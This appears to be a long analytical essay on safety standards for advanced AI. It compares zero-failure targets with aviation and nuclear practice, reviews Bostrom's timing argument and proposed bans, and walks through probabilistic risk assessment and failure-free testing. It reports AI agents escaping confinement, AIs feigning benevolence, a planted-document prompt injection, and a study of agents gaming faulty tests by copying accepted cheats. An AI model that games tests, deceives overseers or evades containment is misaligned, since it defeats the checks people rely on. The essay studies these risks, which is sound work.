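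Regulators first applied their one-in-a-billion limit to Concorde, an aircraft for which they had almost no relevant experience. It needed new wings, new alloys and unusual landing gear, so the safety record of ordinary airliners was little help in predicting its own. Only 14 Concordes entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. Downer counts this as a record ten times worse than that of conventional airliners, though one crash is weak evidence for a rate.

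Nuclear reactors have the same problem. There were only about 400 in 2011, of many designs, and after Chernobyl and Fukushima experts argued that the accidents had little bearing on other plants. If the experts were right, the industry could learn little from those accidents. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, which is several times the rate allowed by the US goal of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

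### What carries over to a system that keeps changing

Downer's account supports the claim that extreme reliability comes from surviving failures and studying them. It also counts against a zero-failure standard as a general rule for new technology. If governments had imposed one on aviation in 1929, they would have ended the industry before it could learn to build safe aircraft.

AI developers can gather experience faster than aircraft makers. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would accumulate about 80 million agent-hours in sixteen weeks of continuous work. But a model can become outdated in that time. Once a new model replaces it, the value of the agents' record depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one.

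Some lessons carry over from one AI model to the next, because most current models are neural networks that developers train in broadly similar ways. An attack that works on one often works on the next. But the lessons that gave aviation the last few decimal places of its reliability were much narrower, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines". Each extra nine in a reliability of 99.99% requires engineers to understand conditions ten times rarer than before. Such specific knowledge is the first to go out of date when a design changes.

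A developer could copy aviation by freezing a model for years and changing it only in small steps, but someone would have to decide which changes count as small. Downer notes that aviation regulators have never perfectly defined a "light modification", even though an aircraft has parts that an inspector can compare. The developer would also give up most of what makes recursive self-improvement attractive.

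Airliner makers also benefited because air forces, which accept far more risk, tried new technology first. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing in a contained environment. Yampolskiy argued on The Great Simplification that testing is no longer a safe stage before release, because a sufficiently capable system could escape during the tests.

### Evident and hidden failures

Learning from a failure also requires someone to notice it. In his MIRI essay, Joe Rogero borrows a distinction from reliability engineering. An *evident failure* shows up in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car, while a *hidden failure* goes unnoticed until the part is needed, like a flat spare. A refinery valve that has stuck open may cause no trouble for years. But if a furnace malfunctions, nobody can shut off the fuel, and what should have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

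Obvious failures tend to get fixed as long as they don't destroy everything at once. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and inspectors then reportedly found badly bolted panels on other aircraft. For a safety engineer, this is close to the ideal failure, because it was frightening enough to force an investigation but killed nobody.

AI developers deliberately try to produce evident failures. In a honeypot test, they put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them, and watch what it does. If it deceives them, they can learn from the failure. But training the model to pass is dangerous, because it rewards getting better at deception and at gaming the test as well as honest behaviour. Rogero fears that developers are turning evident failures into hidden ones this way.

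Refineries look for hidden failures in valves by operating them on a schedule. This works because a valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, which may not be true of an AI system. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since people would shut it down if it showed its aims early. If so, a long run of good behaviour from an AI would be much weaker evidence of safety than the same run from a valve.

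Yampolskiy gave a recent example on The Great Simplification. He said that thousands of OpenAI agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints and break out of confinement, and that it took months for anyone to detect it. He asked what else people have failed to notice. However, people did discover this failure while they could still respond, so it was the kind of accident that aviation learned from. The delay is still worrying because a system capable of irrecoverable harm might have needed less time.

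### "Never" as a number: nuclear weapons

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accept the usual objection that nothing has a zero chance of failing, and call a record of no successful attacks "unachievable". They write that any security system that hasn't failed yet will eventually fail. Critics of the zero-failure standard conclude that engineers have to aim for a small probability of failure instead, and their strongest example is nuclear weapons.

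Designers of American nuclear weapons follow an "always/never" rule, under which a weapon must always detonate when the president orders it to and never otherwise. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

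In 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, because nobody can check a design against the word "never". The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. A stockpile of 30,000 weapons that just met the limit for normal conditions would have a total chance of about one in 33,000.

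This case shows that engineers can take an absolute demand seriously and still need a failure probability above zero as a design target. They could not crash a million bombers to show that the weapons met those numbers, so they also changed the weapons. A component called a strong link blocks the firing current unless it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Another component, called a weak link, is essential to detonation and fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a burning weapon loses the ability to detonate before the strong link can fail.

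Such a design relies on physical facts that stay the same for decades. A warhead doesn't rewrite its own firing circuit or look for a way around the strong link. Unless it started a war, an accidental detonation would also leave survivors who could redesign the remaining weapons. The nuclear example therefore supports a numerical target for self-improving AI less than it first seems to.

The "always" demand matters too, because it assumed that governments would keep their weapons. They could have met the "never" demand exactly by dismantling them, since a dismantled bomb can't detonate by accident. They accepted a small chance of disaster because they had already decided to keep the weapons. AI companies that set a risk target for superintelligence have likewise already decided to build it.

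### Many failures are recoverable

None of the failures on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list was irrecoverable for humanity, although in one a robot killed a worker. They don't ask for a zero-failure standard for every AI error, which would be absurd. They regard failures of narrow AI as about as serious as ordinary security breaches.

A zero-failure standard is therefore sensible only for irrecoverable failures, with ordinary risk targets for everything else. This extends the practice of aviation regulators, who already set stricter limits for worse harms. But failures are hard to sort correctly while they are happening. An agent that obtains a password it shouldn't have may have caused a trivial breach or taken the first step in an escape. Operators who can't tell which would have to stop and investigate every such breach, as a railway does when a train passes a red signal.

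A system's intelligence is a poor guide to whether its failures are irrecoverable. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. Its software was very simple by today's standards, yet an error in it could have contributed to a nuclear war. The possible harm depended on what people had connected the system to. A zero-failure standard that covers only superintelligence would miss cases like this.

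### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now argues that refusing to build it is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Yampolskiy and others have made.

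His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold falls to one in three.

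People could also wait for the technology to become safer. In Bostrom's timing model, one person in 40 dies each year of delay, while research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch. It is worth waiting as long as another year of research saves more expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. Write *m*₀ for the death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* for the rate at which the risk declines. His formula then implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

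(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, the launch point is about 19%. A system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone should wait about nine years, and one that starts at 20% should wait about eight months. If research halves the risk every year, the launch point is about 3%, which is still more than 10,000 times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million.

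Bostrom's results depend heavily on counting only people who are alive now. He acknowledges this limit, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. His earlier work showed that, for someone who also counts future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

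In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the omission reckless and doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a blanket prohibition.

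Counting future generations still doesn't justify requiring zero risk from AI, because delay can also end in extinction, for instance through a pandemic or nuclear war. Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In that model, waiting makes sense as long as the proportion of AI risk that research removes each year is larger than the annual chance of extinction from other causes. Someone who puts that chance at one in 1,000 should keep waiting until research removes less than a thousandth of the remaining AI risk per year. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational.

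This objection is harder for defenders of a zero-failure standard to answer than the daily death toll, because it compares one irrecoverable failure with another. It justifies a much longer delay than Bostrom's model does, but not waiting forever while other risks accumulate.

Defenders can reply that narrow AI would provide most of the benefits. Yampolskiy has said since 2016 that systems built for one domain could cure particular diseases without the dangers of general intelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would change his answer. He calculates that if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would involve fewer deaths than ten years at today's rates. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether specialised AI can slow ageing, which neither of them can yet show.

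Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence, then pause for a few months or years to study the finished system before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage. But his model puts all the risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch, so it assumes that the system stays contained during the pause. If Yampolskiy is right that such a system could escape while people are testing it, the pause is itself extremely dangerous.

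### A standard that amounts to a ban

If nobody can meet a standard, imposing it has the same effect as banning the technology. Critics consider this a defect because a developer who cuts the risk by a factor of 100 fails just like one who does nothing, so the standard gives nobody a reason to make a system safer.

Others accept that a zero-failure standard is a ban and think a ban is correct. Rogero points out that mature industries don't begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee at the required level of confidence. On this view, leaving superintelligence unbuilt would be an ordinary result of a risk assessment, and a developer couldn't justify proceeding by saying the test was too hard.

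Yampolskiy has changed his mind about bans. In 2016, he and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce one, because falling hardware costs would let small teams build a general intelligence, perhaps in a garage. By September 2026, he was calling for a permanent ban and said a pause would not be enough. He wanted the United States and China to press the leading laboratories to stop at the same time, and observed that only those two countries were then training the most powerful systems. This concentration makes a ban more feasible now than he expected in 2016, but his earlier objection would apply again if the necessary hardware became cheap.

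The argument for a permanent ban also applies to the ban itself. The ban must hold every year with no end date, and one secret project could defeat it. If the chance of a successful violation is 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century is 63%. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a ban lasts until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could enforce it. He also warns that enforcement could require a powerful system of surveillance and control, and that an exemption for national security would push the work into military programmes.

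Supporters of a ban have a good answer for the near future, while training a leading model still takes a large data centre with specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Many violations would therefore be easy to notice. Inspectors could find an illegal project, shut it down and improve the rules before it did anything irreversible. This would let governments learn from a ban's failures, a chance engineers would not have if a superintelligence failed.

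Even so, a ban would leave some risk. Rogero very roughly guesses that an international ban would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in safety research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from the 5% in the survey of AI experts, these measures would at best reduce the risk to one in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's figure of three in a million. Rogero doesn't think anyone can get the risk as low as Compton's figure.

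Supporters also disagree about when, if ever, a ban should end. Rogero wants one that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares seek a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky calls it "an enormously strong statement" to say that something cannot be done, since this rules out every method anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy makes that statement anyway, so he wants a permanent ban. A temporary ban needs a test for when to lift it. If that test is zero irrecoverable failures, developers will have to provide something close to a proof, because a clean record will not be enough.

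## Probabilistic risk assessment: from a list of failures to a probability

To meet a risk target, a developer has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor meltdowns. They turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a disaster down into smaller failures that do happen, such as a stuck valve or a missed alarm, and calculates how often enough of them would happen together to cause the disaster.

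### The steps

In a hypothetical case, AI agents are writing the training code for their successor, and the operator wants to know how often one of them might copy itself to an outside computer. The operator has three safeguards: an action screen, a network block and a shutdown procedure.

The assessor first lists the *initiating events*, which are events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe in a reactor. For AI, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a web page from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), suggests a hostile user who gets round a model's restrictions, further training that changes its behaviour, a mistake about important information, or a sudden jump in capability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends grouping similar scenarios into classes, because adding details to each one would make the list unmanageable.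 The final probability doesn't include any failure left off the list, however likely that failure is.

An *event tree* then follows one initiating event forward. At each safeguard the tree forks, with one branch for success and one for failure. Suppose agents try to copy themselves out twice a year, and each safeguard fails once in every 100 demands (a demand is an occasion when it has to work). All three fail at a rate of

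2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002 per year

or once in 500,000 years.

A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to its causes, and it can supply the figure of one in 100. Take the shutdown procedure. It fails if no alarm sounds, OR the operator reacts too late, OR the power switch jams. No alarm sounds only if monitor A misses the attempt AND monitor B misses it too. If the causes are independent, the assessor multiplies probabilities at an AND and, as long as they are small, adds them at an OR. With monitors that each miss one attempt in 20, an operator who is too late once in 200 times and a switch that jams once in 400, the shutdown fails with a probability of

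(0.05 × 0.05) + 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.01

The assessor also looks for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. The shutdown procedure has three: both monitors together, the operator alone, and the switch alone. If both monitors run on the same server, the failure of that server is a fourth. Finding it may be more useful than the final probability, because two monitors on one server provide much less protection than they appear to.

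The probabilities can come from operating records, tests, engineering models, expert opinion and data from similar equipment, according to Paté-Cornell. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, learned from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Where nobody has counted failures, assessors use *Bayesian* probabilities, which express how strongly all the available evidence supports a claim. Paté-Cornell thinks experts are most useful on the parts of a problem where they have real experience, and warns that some "may not even know what they do not know".

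When assessors combine the figures, they need the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In the invented case, the second factor is the probability that the network block fails *when the screen has already failed*. This equals the block's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent.

Finally, the assessor reports how uncertain the total is. To estimate this, the assessor usually gives each input a range of values instead of a single number. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it doesn't include the chance that the tree itself is wrong.

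### The 1975 reactor study

Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The method's best-known early test was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, and his team examined two American plants in detail. They used event trees to trace accidents and fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

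In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but was confident that the study had greatly understated the error bounds on its accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. The data were often thin, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study's team had no good way to quantify failures with a shared cause. In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

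Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a relief valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The team had identified an important kind of accident, but had explained poorly how uncertain its probabilities were. Regulators went on to use PRA widely to find weaknesses in plants, which depends less on an accurate estimate of total risk.

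### When safeguards fail together

A fire in 1975 had shown how badly the assumption of independence can fail. A worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to some insulation. The fire spread along the cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Those systems had separate pumps and valves, but their cables ran through the same space. Operators cooled the core by other means.

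Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Typical causes include earthquakes, floods, a design error that several parts share, and a technician who makes the same mistake on each part.

A small common-cause fraction can dominate the result. In the invented case, three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands all fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The common cause strikes with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per demand. The other 95% of failures are still independent, so the total is

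0.0005 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. This is 500 times the independent figure. At two attempts a year, the expected time between escapes falls from 500,000 years to 1,000.

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind hardly helps when failures can share a cause. If all four are independent, the joint failure rate falls to one in 100 million, but if 5% of failures disable all four, it stays at about one in 2,000. To reduce the rate of common-cause failure to one in a million, the operator would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. A claim of extreme safety that rests on several moderately good safeguards therefore depends mostly on how rarely they fail together.

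### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a system that improves itself into a superintelligence. At the top is a global catastrophe, and it requires six conditions:

- It is possible to reach superintelligence through self-improvement.
- Somebody builds a "seed" AI that can start the process.
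- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum did not put numbers on the tree because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Giving each condition one chance in ten and multiplying would produce one in a million, lower than the three in a million attributed to Compton. But that calculation treats the conditions as independent, and they are closely related. An AI that is good at hiding its aims could both pass the tests of its goals and trick the people guarding it, so if one of those safeguards has failed, the other probably has too.

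The logic of the tree can affect the result even more than the probabilities entered in it. Barrett and Baum consider four kinds of measure that people might build into the seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system changes, openness to correction, and a catch-all for anything else. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or all four are necessary. Suppose each fails independently one time in ten. If one is enough, this line of defence fails only when all four do, which happens once in 10,000 times. If all four are necessary, any single failure defeats it, which happens 34% of the time. Barrett and Baum mark such places with an "AND/OR?" gate and suggest giving each version a probability. At even odds, the chance of failure is about 17%, almost all of it from the version in which all four are necessary.

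Their own account of containment shows how easily an assessor can confuse "or" with "and". They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as requiring both. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because a system that never becomes superintelligent lacks the means to escape. If each failure independently has a 10% chance, the probability that containment fails is 19% with "or" and 1% with "and".

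### PRA for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out CARMA's adaptation of PRA for general-purpose models in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, along with a spreadsheet workbook that leads assessors through the method. Traditional PRA works for a power grid because an engineer can divide the grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that it doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable AI might fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the traditional assessor's problem to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

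Assessors go through *aspects* of the system instead of its parts. An aspect can be a capability, such as planning, or knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biochemistry. It can also be an *affordance*, which is a tool, form of access or other feature of the system's surroundings that lets it act, or an area of life that the system could harm. For each aspect, assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, keep the others fixed, and work out what new harms become possible. They consider harm from competence, such as a well-planned attack on infrastructure, and from incompetence, such as a bad prediction that misleads the managers of a nuclear plant. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, since a model with hacking skills becomes more dangerous once it has internet access.

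Next they trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The model retrieves it later during a routine query, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. The assessors estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For a simple case of misuse, this gives

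P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Few of these steps have a track record, so assessors choose bands instead of exact numbers. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The six severity bands run from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for money, jobs and the environment. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. An event that kills at least 700 people and has a probability of 1% to 10% gets level 6. So does one that kills at least 500 million and has a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. At the bottom of these bands, the expected deaths are seven for the first event and five for the second. The table therefore roughly follows expected deaths and, unlike the Dutch nuclear rule, is not stricter about large disasters.

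Bands also avoid false precision, but the published table has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. An assessor therefore couldn't use it to classify a failure as rare as one in a billion, the aircraft limit.

The summary "report card" gives the highest risk level found in any scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging wouldn't dilute the worst findings. But a risk target normally applies to total risk. If ten separate scenarios would each kill 500 million people and each had a probability of one in 500, the chance of at least one happening would be about one in 50. The table puts that at level 9, but the report card would show level 8. A company could use the report card to find its worst hazard or compare two models, but not to show that its total risk was below a limit.

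Self-improvement also makes it harder to decide what an assessment should cover. Assessors have to record whether they are assessing a single build or a whole product line, including future versions. An assessment of a single build no longer applies once that build is replaced, while covering future versions means estimating probabilities for systems that don't exist yet. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a new assessment after every major update.

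They acknowledge that the estimates depend on expert judgement, and they leave failures that several AI systems share to future research. When the paper came out, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and case studies of the method were still to come.

### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A *bow-tie* diagram joins the two kinds of tree. A fault tree on the left leads to the central event, and an event tree on the right leads from it to the consequences. A preprint posted in June 2026 uses one to estimate a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. If the annual probability is constant over 44 years, that is about one in 320 per year.

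The left side of the diagram has six threats: recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, goals that people can no longer correct, sabotage of the off switch, and malicious use. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. Recursive self-improvement starts at 15%. Its barriers are containment, which fails 60% of the time, limits on computing power (40%), and alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI pursue the goals people intend (45%). The threat therefore contributes

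0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The authors do the same for the other five threats and add up the results.

The inputs are judgements based on surveys, books and reports. The paper notes that many of them were inferred because no source gave the figure directly. The 60% for containment, for example, draws on informal role-playing games in which someone posing as a confined AI often persuaded a human guard to release it.

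The interval is narrow for such rough inputs. Each input had a range, such as 10% to 20% for the start of recursive self-improvement and 50% to 70% for the failure of containment. A computer drew a value for each input independently, calculated the total and repeated this 1,000 times. When the draws are independent, high values for some inputs tend to cancel low values for others. For the same reason, the average of 20 dice is nearly always close to 3.5, even though a single die often lands on one or six. The simulated total could reach 18% only if most of the inputs came out high in the same run.

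Independent draws don't account for errors that the inputs share, and most of the inputs came from the same few sources. If those sources are too optimistic about AI safety in general, most of the inputs will be wrong in the same direction. Several barriers also appear under more than one threat. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each protect against three of the six threats. If the computer drew a new value each time a barrier appeared, as the description implies, a single run could treat the same alignment techniques as strong against deception and weak against recursive self-improvement.

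The preprint's sensitivity analysis sets all six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges, then to the top, and leaves the barriers unchanged. The estimate is 8.2% at the low settings and 17.9% at the high ones, a range three times as wide as the 90% interval. The table adds two calculations from the preprint's published inputs.

| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control by 2070 |
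|---|---|
| All inputs independently (reported 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Six starting probabilities together, barriers unchanged (reported sensitivity range) | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All inputs rising and falling together (recalculated 90% interval) | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Every input at its best value, then at its worst | 4% to 30% |

Inputs that always rise and fall together and inputs that are fully independent are both extreme cases. The truth is probably somewhere between, and a fair interval would be several times as wide as the one reported. The Lewis group made much the same complaint about the reactor study in 1978.

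A wider interval accounts for uncertainty about the inputs but not for barriers that fail together, which would raise the central estimate. At the stated failure rates, the risk is highest if all the barriers against a threat fail whenever the strongest one does. Recursive self-improvement would then contribute 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percentage points instead of 1.6. Making the same change for every threat raises the total from about 12% to 38%. The paper acknowledges that correlated failures could make the risk higher than its estimate, yet it also describes the narrow interval as a sign that the model is robust under its assumptions.

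The low severity score on the right side of the diagram offers no reassurance about what would follow a loss of control. The authors report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, and conclude that emergency measures would prevent most of the harm. But their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the authors add up six consequences that could all happen together.

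### Do AI safeguards fail independently?

An AI company's safeguards are often AI models themselves, and they have more in common than two pumps in a reactor do. They may come from the same developer, be trained on the same data and read the same logs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much one AI agent's misconduct affects others, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

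Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to cheat and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent could pass by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". The cheating rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

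Based on these figures, an assessment that assumes independence could greatly underestimate the risk. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three cheat about once in 2,900 cases. If the first cheats 7% of the time and the other two then see that its cheat was accepted, all three cheat about once in 16. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from experiments with different instructions, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain.

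Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The tendency varied widely between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that failures can spread between agents, but they don't provide a common-cause fraction that an assessor could apply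 to other systems.

The agents in these experiments were mostly workers, and a safeguard might behave differently. One experiment included an AI reviewer that read each program and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. This shows that two copies of a model with different jobs don't necessarily fail together, which is good news for companies that use a model to check copies of itself.

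But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although the reviewer had rejected it more than 99% of the time. An ordinary event tree would end the branch at the rejection and mark the outcome as safe. In the experiment, the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, so a rejection could still lead to further failures. An assessor would need to add a branch for what happens after each rejection.

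Warnings helped when they came early enough. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. An operator could also choose safeguards with less in common, such as monitors from different developers and a power switch that no software controls.

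Self-improvement makes that separation harder to maintain. An AI that designs its successor might also write the code that monitors it, so a flaw in the designer could end up in both the successor and the monitoring code. Failures could also be deliberate. A flood is no more likely when the backup pump is under repair, but an AI that wanted to escape could wait until several safeguards were weak. Failure rates from tests of one safeguard at a time would then understate how often safeguards fail together.

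Operators can measure part of this dependence by running all safeguards against the same simulated escape attempts and counting the joint failures. Without this measurement, an assessor has little basis for choosing the common-cause fraction. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, a fraction of 1% gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000, and a fraction of 50% gives one in 200.

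## What testing without failures can show

An operator could also skip the fault tree, run the whole contained system for a long time and count the escapes. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, but that limit is usually higher than people expect.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability

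(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would be an even bigger stroke of luck. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a thousand trials, that limit is about one in 330. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. One failure during the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/*n*.

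To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the aircraft limit, an operator would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform, running simultaneously, would accumulate those hours in a little over eleven years if none of them changed during that time.

But more copies also mean more chances to fail. Those 30,000 agents accumulate about 80 million hours in sixteen weeks. If none of them escaped in that time, the upper limit on the escape rate would be one in 27 million agent-hours, or one escape in just over five weeks for the whole fleet. However large a fleet is, a clean record only rules out failures more frequent than about one in a third of the time the fleet has been running.

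### Flight software and the limits of debugging

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever an input triggers a bug, so its failures look random only because its inputs are random. Testing ten copies of the program until the first failure would take about 114,000 years, and budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

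Butler and Finelli used published data from six programs to try to predict the reliability of a program's final version from how quickly it improved as programmers fixed bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, removing each further bug would cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The program would meet the aircraft requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but failures would become so rare that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the generous assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

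In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

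A fix can also introduce a new bug, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. Most models of improving reliability assume that fixes work. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a fix has done no harm is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. A self-improving AI makes changes far larger than a bug fix, so this objection applies to it more strongly.

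Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion, or roughly one in 100 million per hour at one input per second. If the failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

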